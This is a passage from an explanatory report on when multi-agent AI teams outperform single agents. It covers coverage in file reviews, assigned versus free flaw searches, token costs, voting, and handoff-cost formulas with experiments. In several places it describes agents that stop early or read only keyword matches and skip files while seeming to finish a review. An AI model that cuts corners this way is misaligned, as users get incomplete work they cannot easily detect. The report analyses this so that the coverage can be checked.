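The method doesn't force the model to cover the whole text. The model may write a loop over every slice, or it may search for a few keywords and read only the matches. Dynamic workflows have the same weakness, because Claude writes the program. Still, the loop is easier to check than the way an agent reads, because Claude Code can show the user the program before it runs, and the user can see from a few lines whether it goes through every file.

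### Assigned areas or a free search

An orchestrator can assign each agent an area or let the agents choose where to look. Anthropic's security researchers have assigned areas for some time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. Claude first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. The researchers then start one agent per file, beginning with the highest-rated, and a final agent judges whether each reported flaw is real and important. Assigning different files keeps the agents from reporting the same flaw hundreds of times.

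Copies of one model risk duplicating each other's work because they can make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. Agents splitting up a review might similarly all start with the same file.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison between assigning agents areas to search and letting them search freely. In the assigned version, independent agents running Mythos Preview each searched a set section of the core code. In the free version, 45 agents received the same prompt to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. They could search anywhere in the code, coordinate on a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid.

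The agents with assigned areas used 6.5 million tokens to find 21 flaws, or about one per 310,000 tokens. The agents free to search anywhere used 27 million to find 266, or about one per 100,000. But about half of the free group's flaws were outside the core directories assigned to the other agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within those directories, so much of the free group's advantage came from having more places to search.

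Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the free group missed nine of the 21 that the assigned agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. The assigned agents missed far more. If half of the flaws the free group found, about 133, were in the core directories, the assigned agents found only 12 of those. Assigning an agent to every area ensures that each area is searched, but not that the search is thorough.

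The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both methods missed. The free group found 12 of the assigned agents' 21 flaws, or 57%. If the 133 flaws it found in the core directories were the same share of all the flaws there, the total was about 133 / 0.57 = 233. The two methods together found about 142. The true total is probably higher than 233, because both methods are more likely to find the easy flaws, which inflates the overlap.

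Assigning areas to agents gives the user a record of where each one was sent, so if an area produces no findings, the user knows an agent was told to search it and can send another. However, no agent looks outside the assigned areas, even in places that seem promising. Agents that choose where to search can follow up on what they find, and those in Anthropic's group also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to prove better than independent searching in the future. But the agents in the group went wherever they expected to find flaws most easily, so a lack of findings in one area may mean only that none of them looked there.

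Which of these matters more depends on the request. A free search may be better for finding as many flaws as possible on a given budget. But a review of all 80 files requires assigned areas, because agents searching freely could find many flaws in 11 files and leave the other 69 unreviewed. The two methods can be combined by assigning one subagent to each file and using the remaining budget for a group that searches freely.

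## Do teams do better because they split the work or because they spend more?

Splitting the work and using more tokens both matter, but many of the reported gains come from comparisons in which the team used more tokens. On short reasoning problems, one agent with the same budget usually does about as well as a team, and so does a simple vote among several independent answers. Splitting looks most useful for tasks made up of many separate items. In the most striking test of such a task, costs were nearly equal, but the winning design also used ordinary code for part of the work.

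### Teams on broad searches

The best-known result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 that sent subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 to search the web in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided the search among subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. Like the 80-file review, this task involved a long list of similar items.

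The team also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, teams used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, since an agent typically used about four times as many as a chat and a team about 15 times as many. Anthropic says teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test in which agents look for a single well-hidden fact, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

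That correlation doesn't show whether a single agent with four times the tokens would have done as well as the team. It might not have been able to use them all, since the lead agent's context was cut off at 200,000 tokens. Each subagent had its own context, so splitting the work also made it possible to use more tokens.

BrowseComp tests deep search, so it is a poor stand-in for a task with a long list of items. *WideSearch* (Wong et al., 2026) introduced a test of wide search, in which agents collect facts about many things and return them in a table. The best system it first tested completed only 7% of the tasks, although people who had enough time and checked each other's work could complete nearly all of them. Later papers mostly report item F1, a score for individual table entries. It combines precision, the share of the agent's entries that are correct, with recall, the share of the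 required entries that it found. Recall is close to coverage, because an agent that stops early loses recall even if everything it returns is right.

Two papers from July 2026 compare single agents with teams on this test. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) does so for three models, and *SearchOS-V1* (2026) compares two single-agent methods with several teams. The table shows how each score changed from one agent to a team, using the better single agent and the best team from *SearchOS-V1*:

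| Test | Precision | Recall | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8 → 40.0 | 17.8 → 30.0 | 20.8 → 32.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.3 → 60.4 | 35.2 → 50.5 | 38.7 → 52.8 |
| Strongest of the three models | 68.4 → 72.4 | 61.1 → 63.4 | 63.0 → 65.6 |
| *SearchOS-V1* | 83.8 → 83.9 | 72.9 → 79.7 | 75.2 → 80.3 |

The two weaker models gained 11 and 14 points of F1 from working as a team, and the strongest gained fewer than three. In *SearchOS-V1*, the whole gain came from recall, as one would expect if the team covered more of the list. But the winning team was the paper's own system. The other three teams scored between 73.8 and 76.0, about the same as the better single agent.

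The difference can be much bigger on a single question. In an example from *Web2BigTable* (2026), the task was to list research papers from two organisations, one with about 120 papers and the other with about ten. Single agents running GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash returned 29 and 23 rows. A team returned 67, and 134 once it could use skills it had learned beforehand, including how to divide this kind of search. This example favours the team; over the whole WideSearch test, as run for *SearchOS-V1*, the same system scored slightly lower than the better single agent.

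None of these scores is adjusted for how much each side spent. The choice of model can also matter more than whether one agent or a team does the work. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on WideSearch with a search tool and up to 25 turns. The model scored 84.0% item F1, higher than any team in the table.

On BrowseComp, recent gains from teams have been small. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs, but does not specify whether that means percentage points. AgentWiki, an online reference, lists a similar gain for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, from 83.2 alone to 86.3 as a "swarm" of agents. Letting Opus 4.6 filter the output of its tools before reading it was a simpler change and helped far more, raising its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%.

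The 90.2% figure from 2025 and the 2.8% figure from 2026 come from different tests, so the drop between them doesn't measure how much teams' advantage has shrunk. But single agents have become better at using a large budget. On BrowseComp, Anthropic let three models compact their context and continue. As the budget for this grew, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43%, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84%. Sonnet 4.5 couldn't turn extra tokens into better answers by itself, so it would have had more to gain from a team than the Opus models.

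### What the extra tokens pay for

The 2025 figures fit Anthropic's later estimate that a team uses three to ten times as many tokens as one agent, with the extra tokens spent on repeated background, messages and handoff summaries. Because of this extra computation, a team often takes longer than a single agent, even though its members work at the same time. Anthropic therefore regards thoroughness, not speed, as the main benefit of working in parallel.

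Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes some of this overhead in one Claude Code session where four subagents were restructuring a program. Two of them worked on different files in the same area, and each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before it could start. The orchestrator also checked on its subagents twice by fetching a full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and both transcripts stayed in its context for the rest of the session. Garg had no token counts for individual calls, so the account doesn't show how many tokens each mistake used.

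Subagents start with fresh contexts, which saves money, but the saving can disappear if they all have to read the same background material. In the earlier example of 50 files of 4,000 tokens each, 50 subagents processed 250,000 tokens, while a single agent with cheap caching cost the equivalent of 690,000. Suppose that reviewing any file also requires reading 20,000 tokens of shared code. The single agent reads that code once, and keeping it in context then costs a tenth of the full price, so the total rises to about 808,000. If each subagent reads the shared code afresh, the team's total rises to 1.25 million, about one and a half times the single agent's. Giving each subagent several related files would reduce the repetition.

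How a team is arranged also affects how many tokens it uses. Kim's *Compositional Skill Execution in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* compared four single models with four kinds of team over 132 trials of a three-stage task. A team of mid-priced models needed no more rounds than a premium model working alone, but used five times as many tokens. One badly chosen arrangement used 55 times as many tokens as the best baseline.

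### One agent and a team on the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens to separate the effect of splitting the work from the effect of using more tokens. Thinking tokens are those a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding its prompt and final answer.

They first argue that a single agent should have the advantage in principle. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that the members of a team pass to one another. If the messages are produced from *C* alone, a result called the data processing inequality says that

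I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I(*Y*; *C*) is the amount of information that *C* carries about *Y*. In other words, a summary can't tell you more about the answer than the text it summarises. Nor can a team make better use of the summary. Whatever rule the team applies to *M*, an agent with *C* could write the same summary and apply the same rule, so its lowest achievable error rate is at least as good.

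This argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models don't, so Tran and Kiela replace *C* with a degraded version, the part that the model can still use effectively. The inequality doesn't determine whether this degraded context carries more or less information than the team's messages. Anchan and Sen use a model to try to work out whether errors from a growing context outweigh losses at handoffs.

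The argument has a second gap when the single agent cuts corners, because the inequality compares a team with an agent that has all the same information. An agent that opened 11 of 80 files doesn't have the other 69 in *C*. If subagents opened all 80, their messages contain information that the single agent never saw, so the theorem no longer applies.

For the experiments, Tran and Kiela chose questions that require a chain of several facts, from the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each single agent competed with five kinds of team:

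- Sequential: a planner divides the question into steps, and each agent does one step and passes on its result.
- Parallel subtasks: a planner divides the question into independent parts for different agents.
- Roles: two agents try to answer the question, one extracts facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- Debate: two agents answer, then criticise and improve on each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks the best answer.

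In all but the ensemble and debate, a further agent combined the results. In debate, a final agent chose between the two improved answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the four models and both benchmarks:

| Thinking budget | One agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
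| 1,000 tokens | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was ahead of every team. By 10,000 tokens, three of the teams had almost caught up, but the two that divided the question were still about three to four points behind. Most teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, where the models could barely reason, but even there the budgets weren't equal. On FRAMES, the sequential and debate teams running Gemini 2.5 Pro had a reported usage of about 300 tokens on a budget of 100, because Google treats the budget as a guide, not a hard limit.

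Teams beat the single agent in some settings, which the averages don't show. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, debate scored 47.0%, clearly ahead of the single agent's 41.9%. The single agent reached 45.5% when prompted to consider several interpretations of the question before answering. That prompt helped mainly the Gemini models, which otherwise left much of their token budget unused.

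Both sides in this experiment had the same token limit, but they often used very different amounts. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, a single Qwen3 agent used 1,307 on average and scored 26.3%. The ensemble used 5,571 and got the same score. This strengthens the case for the single agent on these questions. But on a task where more work would help, an agent that stops after using 13% of its limit could lose to a team that keeps going.

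The researchers' error analysis contains a hint of that. They compared a single agent with the sequential team on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens. The single agent was right and the team wrong on 124 questions, while the team was right and the single agent wrong on 72. On the 72 questions the single agent missed, it had considered about half as many people, places and other entities as the team, and the correct answer appeared in its thinking only 12.5% of the time. On the 124 the team missed, it had explored more widely than the single agent but often drifted away from the question.

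Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction that teams would become competitive once a single agent's context was degraded. They damaged the thinking text that Qwen3 had produced and had the model answer from it. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led the sequential team by 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Replacing 70% with a mask symbol instead of random tokens gave the team a lead of about one point.

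This shows that a team can cope better with badly corrupted reasoning, but random tokens are a poor imitation of a long file review. The condition closest to a file review inserted as many as 30 irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which might resemble similar code from other files. The single agent stayed ahead however many sentences were inserted, scoring 25.6% to the team's 23.3% with all 30.

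Even the largest budget in the table, 10,000 tokens, fits easily in one call. The prompts contained the question and no documents, so a single agent had little in its context besides its own thinking, whereas the 80-file review would put about 240,000 tokens there. The experiment is good evidence that splitting a short chain of reasoning doesn't help, but it provides little evidence about whether splitting helps when the context is long.

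### Voting among independent runs

A team calls a model several times, which can help even if the agents never communicate. The simplest way to use extra calls is to run the same prompt *N* times and take the most common answer. If a team does better than a single run but no better than this vote, its advantage came from the extra attempts and not from how it divided the work.

Voting removes errors that strike the runs independently, because it is unlikely that most runs will go wrong by chance at once. It can't remove errors that the runs share. If a misleading comment in a file fools the model, it may fool every copy. Anchan and Sen describe this with a simple "common-shock" model. Each run fails with probability *ε*. With probability *ρ*, something common to all the runs decides the outcome, so that they all succeed or all fail together. Otherwise they are independent. For an odd number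 of runs, the vote then fails with probability

*ρε* + (1 − *ρ*) × P(more than half of *N* independent runs fail)

As *N* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is, so the failure rate can't fall below *ρε*. With Anchan and Sen's illustrative values of *ε* = 5.5% and *ρ* = 0.12, the floor is 0.66%:

| Runs | Failure rate if all errors were independent | Failure rate with shared errors |
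|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.87% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.79% |
| 11 | 0.001% | 0.66% |

After about five runs, adding more votes barely lowers the error rate. The lowest error rate that voting can reach depends on how the runs share their errors, which the correlation between two runs doesn't fully determine. Anchan and Sen show that with the same 5.5% error rate per run and the same correlation of 0.12, other patterns of shared error could put that minimum anywhere from zero to 3.1%.

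Several agents given the same task may well all stop too early. For example, five agents might each receive all 80 files but open only 11. If they all start at the top of the list, they open the same 11 files and cover 14% of the total. If each picks files at random, they cover about 52% on average. If an orchestrator instead gives each agent its own 16 files, and each still stops after 11, they cover 55 files, or 69%. The agents open 55 files in all three cases, counting repeats, so the difference comes entirely from how the work is divided.

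Most published comparisons don't test anything like this, because they use reasoning questions that every agent receives in full. For those questions, voting is a strong alternative to a team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, summarises a study by Choi and colleagues of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five runs 74.7%. The vote used the debaters' answers from before they read each other's, so the debate took more computation and lowered the score.

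The evidence at equal compute is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., ACL workshop, 2026) compared 34 configurations on two reasoning benchmarks. Debate beat voting by 1.3 percentage points, and mixture-of-agents, in which further agents read several answers and combine them, beat it by 2.7. Voting stopped improving earlier, while the teams continued to gain, particularly on harder tasks. Perhaps the remaining mistakes were shared ones that more votes could not fix, and reading other answers let the agents correct some of them.

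Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found no such gain in a much smaller test of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one of the same benchmarks. Five agents debating for three rounds used as many tokens as about 22 single answers. They scored 56.7%, against 58.1% for a vote among 16 answers, which used fewer tokens. The difference in scores is within the margin of error. Mixture-of-agents clearly did worse, scoring about seven points lower than voting with the same number of tokens. Debate also seemed to create shared errors. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

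The two studies used different models and settings, which could explain the disagreement. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also notes that Wunderlich and colleagues' comparison matched compute only approximately, and not question by question. A wider audit covered nine published studies, including that one. In eight of them, teams did worse on average than voting or another method matched on some resource. Teams had beaten a single run in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these no longer favoured the team when several runs replaced the single one. However, six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the selection probably understates how often teams help.

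Debate, voting and mixture-of-agents all repeat the work instead of dividing it, so their results don't show whether division helps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a test that divided the evidence. Five agents chose among four candidates. Each agent saw only part of the evidence, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong candidate. After a debate, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with the team's 23,604. The agents in the team rarely passed on everything they alone knew. The test used a small model on an artificial task, but it shows that splitting the evidence can greatly reduce accuracy when the answer depends on combining the parts.

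### Automated teams and an expert's design

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests both repeated and divided work. It compares a vote among five answers from a single model with six frameworks that design a team automatically, for example by having a model write and revise the code that coordinates the agents. The tests covered science questions, advanced mathematics, software repair and research across a fixed collection of documents, and used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

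Voting beat most of the frameworks in most of the tests, often at less than a tenth of the cost. On the research task, it beat all six with every model tested. GPT-5 scored 83.9% with voting for $67, while the most expensive framework scored 71.6% for $1,370. The clearest exception was mathematics, where five of the six frameworks beat voting with GPT-5, by up to 4.3 points. The framework with the largest gain cost 11 times as much as voting.

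The frameworks often spent this money on something close to voting. Half of the 14 final designs from one framework, AFlow, just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In another, DyLAN, agents using GPT-5 all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases, so they had nothing to discuss. Giving every agent the same general role worked slightly better than making them specialists. A third framework, MAS-Zero, generated new team designs over several rounds, but its verifier chose an answer from the later rounds less than 15% of the time.

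Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that should suit a team. Each of the 588 problems contains tables of several companies' share prices over 30 days and the trades of two to six investors. In one version, every investor has sold shares in the same company without yet buying them, and the question is which investor could have bought them earliest and still reached a given profit. To answer it, an agent has to find each investor's trades and prices, calculate the profit so far, work out the price needed, and look for dates that meet it. The work for one investor doesn't depend on the work for another until the final comparison.

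The researchers designed a team for this task by hand:

1. One agent reads the problem and lists the investors, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner.
2. For each investor, a second agent extracts the relevant trades and prices.
3. A third agent does the calculations using only that extract.
4. A Python program starts these chains of work for all the investors at once, and compares the results at the end.

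With GPT-5, this expert design solved 96.5% of the problems, compared with 57.0% for voting. The expert design cost $555 for the whole test and voting cost $478, so the 16% difference in spending is very unlikely to explain a gain of almost 40 points. Five of the six automated frameworks cost more than the expert design, but the best of the six solved only about 63%. MAS-Zero cost over $9,000 and solved 33.8%.

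This is the strongest evidence here that how a team divides its work can matter more than how much it spends. The design closely resembles the workflow for reviewing a list of files. A program holds the list and every investor gets the same treatment, so no agent can decide that three of the six investors are enough.

It is less clear which part of the design produced the gain. The program made the final comparison for GPT-5, but not in the voting runs. The separate extraction and calculation steps may also have worked as a checklist. Jwalapuram and colleagues did not test a single agent that followed the same steps, with the same program to keep count and compare dates, but such an agent might have closed much of the gap.

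It is also unclear how much a long context contributed. The paper describes the task as heavy on context and mentions more than 50,000 tokens when describing the extraction agent. But elsewhere it estimates the average problem at 4,281 tokens, based on a word count that probably understates the length of tables full of numbers. Even the larger figure is well below the 240,000 tokens of the 80-file review.

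The same design helped weaker models much less. It raised GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1% to 36.1%, at about a third of the cost of voting, but left GPT-4o almost unchanged at 22.6%. GPT-4o still made mistakes in finding the prices and doing the calculations, and dividing the problem by investor couldn't fix them because it also made them on the individual parts.

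## When does a fresh context repay the cost of a handoff?

A fresh context is worthwhile when it prevents more errors than the handoff causes by losing information. This is usually the case on long tasks, unless the model works equally well however full its context is. Anchan and Sen give a formula for the break-even length, which is 22 steps in their worked example. In their one experiment, with a small model, the split system did better at every length they tried, but it got only about a tenth of the longest tasks right.

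### The attention tax and the handoff tax

In the model, a task is a chain of *L* steps, each one call to a language model. The task succeeds only if every step is right. In the worked example, an agent goes through a ledger one transaction at a time and keeps a running balance.

If a step fails with probability ε, its log-loss is

*g* = −ln(1 − ε)

When the chance of failure is small, the log-loss is almost the same number. A 1% chance of failure is a log-loss of 0.010, and a 5% chance is 0.051. Log-losses can be added across steps, so if the steps of a task have a total log-loss of *G*, the chance that all of them succeed is e^−*G*. Errors compound as before, except that the error rate can now change as the context fills.

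Five numbers describe the ledger. Anchan and Sen chose the values to be plausible and did not measure them:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *c*₀ | Length of the instructions | 1,000 tokens |
| *k* | Context growth: tokens that each step adds | 400 tokens |
| *s* | Length of the summary that a new agent receives | 300 tokens |
| λ | Slope: rise in log-loss for each token in the context | 0.000005 |
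| *h* | Handoff tax: log-loss added by what the summary leaves out | 0.02 |

In the simplest version, log-loss rises linearly with the context load, starting from 0.002 for an empty context. At step *t*, a single agent has *c*₀ + *kt* tokens in its context. At the 22nd transaction it has 9,800 tokens and fails about 5% of the time. At the 100th it has 41,000 and fails about 19% of the time. An agent that has just taken over sees only the instructions, the summary and one transaction, a total of 1,700 tokens, and fails about 1% of the time.

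The attention tax is the difference in log-loss between these two agents at the same step:

attention tax at step *t* = λ(*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*)

A handoff tax of 0.02 means that each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%, because the new agent lacks something its predecessor knew.

### Why the crossover comes at 22 transactions

Suppose that a new agent takes over after every transaction. From the second step on, the team incurs the handoff tax of 0.02 each time and avoids the attention tax. The attention tax is only 0.0005 at step 2, but it grows by λ*k* = 0.002 with each step and first exceeds 0.02 at step 12. Each of the first ten handoffs therefore adds more tax than it avoids, and the team needs about ten more steps to make up the difference.

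Adding up the savings and costs from step 2 to step *L* gives the team's net gain in log-loss:

(*L* − 1) × (λ*kL*/2 − λ*s* − *h*)

This is positive when *L* is greater than 2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*). The shortest task on which the team wins, which can't be less than two steps, is therefore

*L*\* = floor(2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*)) + 1

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. In the example, λ*s* is 0.0015, so the fraction is 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5 and *L*\* is 22. At that length both systems get the whole ledger right about 52% of the time, so the crossover is no sign that either one is reliable.

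Under the formula, the crossover comes earlier when transactions are longer or the slope is steeper, and later when the handoff loses more information. A longer summary preserves more information but also adds to the new agent's load. Anchan and Sen show that the summary is the best length when one more token would reduce the handoff tax by exactly λ, the amount it would add to the attention tax.

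### How many steps to give each agent

Replacing the agent after every transaction is wasteful. If each agent does *m* steps instead, the team pays for a handoff only once every *m* steps, or *h*/*m* per step. In return, each agent's context grows while it works, which adds about λ*km*/2 per step. On a long task, the sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*m* = √(2*h*/(λ*k*))

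For the ledger this is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5 transactions per agent. The choice makes a large difference to a ledger of 100 transactions:

| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance of getting the whole ledger right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 (one agent) | 0 | 0.002% |

With these numbers, giving each agent one transaction is about as bad as giving each agent 20. Dividing the work better also lowers the crossover. It is 22 transactions for a team that hands off after every step, but a single handoff halfway through already helps on a ledger of eight.

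Real error curves don't rise in a straight line forever. If the curve levels off, the attention tax at any one step may never reach the cost of a handoff, in which case a team that hands off after every step never wins. A team with longer turns still can, because one handoff avoids the tax on several steps, and the total avoided before the fresh agent's own context fills up can exceed the handoff cost. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, the handoff cost is 0.204 and the attention tax never exceeds 0.163. A team with one step per agent always loses there, but with two steps per agent it wins on every task of 28 steps or more.

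In a review of 80 unrelated files, the agent reading file 38 needs nothing from the agent that read file 37. The handoff tax is close to zero, so by the formula, one file per agent is better even if the slope is slight. The tax is higher if the files depend on one another.

### A flat curve favours one agent

If a model makes no more errors with a full context than with an empty one, λ is zero and there is no attention tax. A handoff then has drawbacks but no benefit, so a single agent does at least as well as any team, regardless of the task's length or the number of steps per agent. Tran and Kiela used information theory to reach the same conclusion for an agent that uses its context perfectly.

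The slope therefore matters, and it has probably been falling as models get better at using long contexts. If λ in the ledger example were a tenth as large, the crossover would move from 22 transactions to 202, and the best turn would lengthen from about 4.5 transactions to 14. Anchan and Sen predict that each generation of long-context improvement will widen the range of tasks on which a single agent does better.

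*OrchBench* (2026), a simulation of how teams divide up work, shows a similar pattern. When the limit on each agent's context rose from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, the team's average lead in quality over a single agent shrank from 0.302 to 0.007. At the larger limit, the team did worse than the single agent in 82% of the combinations of model and problem. The team kept a large lead (0.362) only on problems with 100 subtasks, where the single agent still had to compress its context 240 times on average. A simulation has its penalties built in, so these results illustrate the trade-off without confirming that real agents face it.

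The curve is also flat for an agent that skips files out of a trained habit, regardless of how much text is in its context. Under Anchan and Sen's model, there is therefore no reason to give such an agent a fresh context.

### One agent that resets its context

The formulas depend on how often the context starts afresh and what each restart loses, not on the number of agents. Anchan and Sen point out that in their model, a single agent that clears its context between parts of a task and continues from a summary is the same as a team. It incurs the same handoff tax and avoids the same attention tax.

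Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, built an agent of this kind. It can open a branch, a temporary context for one subtask. When it closes the branch, the harness removes the steps taken there and keeps only a short message about the outcome. The agent's context never held more than 32,768 tokens, but with ten branches it could use 327,680 in total. They compared it with an agent that ran the same 36-billion-parameter model but kept everything in one context of 327,680 tokens.

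Before any special training, folding answered 42.0% of 150 difficult research questions correctly, compared with 47.8% for the long context. After both agents were trained with reinforcement learning, folding led by 62.0% to 54.0%. But its training included extra penalties, such as one for doing heavy work outside a branch. When trained without them, by the same method as the long-context agent, it scored 56.7%, a lead of only four questions. On software repairs, even the version trained with the penalties was barely ahead, at 58.0% to 57.4%. A reset evidently helps much more if the model has learned when to make one and what to write down.

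Sun and colleagues also trained a version that could run several branches at the same time, as a team would. It read an average of 110 web pages instead of 80, but answered 61.3% of the questions correctly, one question fewer than the version that ran its branches in turn. They suggest that these questions required following one line of search in depth, and that parallel branches might help more with broad searches. In another test, they combined up to 50 easier questions into a single task. Folding's advantage over one long context grew with the number of questions, as we would expect from the attention tax.

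*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that changing agents is harmless. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules, in which a player earns up to five marks per life. Either one agent played eight lives and remembered them all, or a new agent played each life after reading the complete record of the earlier ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent averaged 4.24 marks over the last four lives and the new agents averaged 4.29. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse with new agents and GPT-6 Astra slightly better. For each model, the averages cover the ten games in which short handoff notes had lowered its score most, so any harm from changing agents should have been visible there.

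### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen tested their model on real ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, the same small language model they used in their padded-context experiment. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000 and lists deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and other transactions, each about 400 tokens long. Some transactions can't be processed alone. For instance, a reversal cancels a transaction from three to twelve steps earlier and identifies it only by reference number, so the agent has to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note.

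The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the split system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note of about 300 tokens with the balance, the open items and the last twelve transactions. Both systems received the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths: 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

The single agent's error rate rose steeply with its context load. It got 2.7% of steps wrong below 2,000 tokens, 11% between 8,000 and 10,000, 29% between 20,000 and 25,000, and 71% above 36,000. Some of that rise has other causes. The model thought for longer as the load grew, and 5.1% of its calls hit a limit of 512 tokens. Fees came out wrong whenever the balance was already wrong. Excluding those calls and the fees, the error rate still rose from 2.1% to 60%. Earlier mistakes may also have caused new ones, and the experiment didn't separate that effect from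 the effect of length.

To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen used another 100 ledgers. An agent processed twelve transactions and then the next five in the same conversation, while a new agent processed the same five with only a note. The new agent made fewer errors, 2.0% per step compared with 5.2%, because its context was much shorter. After allowing for that advantage, they estimated that each handoff increased log-loss by 0.036. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true increase could be zero or five times as large.

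From the error curve and the handoff tax, they calculated that splitting should start to win at ten transactions, and how often each system should succeed. The predictions leave out the fees. A run counts as a success if every other transaction is right and every note passes on the balance correctly:

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
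|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The split system did better at all three lengths, and no prediction was off by more than nine percentage points. It also did better on the measure a user would care about, getting the final balance right 64% of the time versus 49%, 18% versus 4%, and 10% versus 0%. Because each agent reread only a short context, the split system processed about 200,000 input tokens per ledger on the longest ledgers, compared with two million for the other system. The two systems had the same limit on each step but not the same total, and the split system's notes were extra. Both wrote about the same number of tokens on the longest ledgers, but the split system wrote twice as many on the shortest.

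Splitting made a hopeless task possible, but the system got only 10 of 100 balances right. A fresh agent still got 2 to 3% of its steps wrong, and over 100 steps that error rate is enough to spoil most ledgers, even if long contexts and lost information cause no errors.

The agreement with the predictions is also limited evidence. Anchan and Sen settled on their method of analysis after all the runs were complete, although they calculated the predictions without using the split system's results. They tested one small model, at its lowest reasoning setting, on one task. All three ledger lengths lie beyond the predicted crossover, so nobody has yet tested the prediction that a single agent wins on shorter ledgers. Given the measurement uncertainty, the crossover could be anywhere from about 6 to 27 transactions.

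The harness in this experiment supplied every transaction in turn, so neither system could stop early or skip one. The results therefore cover only mistakes in work the systems attempted.

### Some handoffs lose more than others

The model gives every handoff the same cost, but the cost depends on what the next agent needs to know. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* compares a team whose members exchange short messages with a single agent that follows the same plan and keeps everything in its context. Both had the same limit on the total number of steps. The table shows the team's lead in percentage points on three of the tests, with the weakest model on the left:

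| Test | What the message has to convey | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | Exact IDs, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| TravelPlanner (hard constraints) | Details that keep a whole itinerary consistent | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

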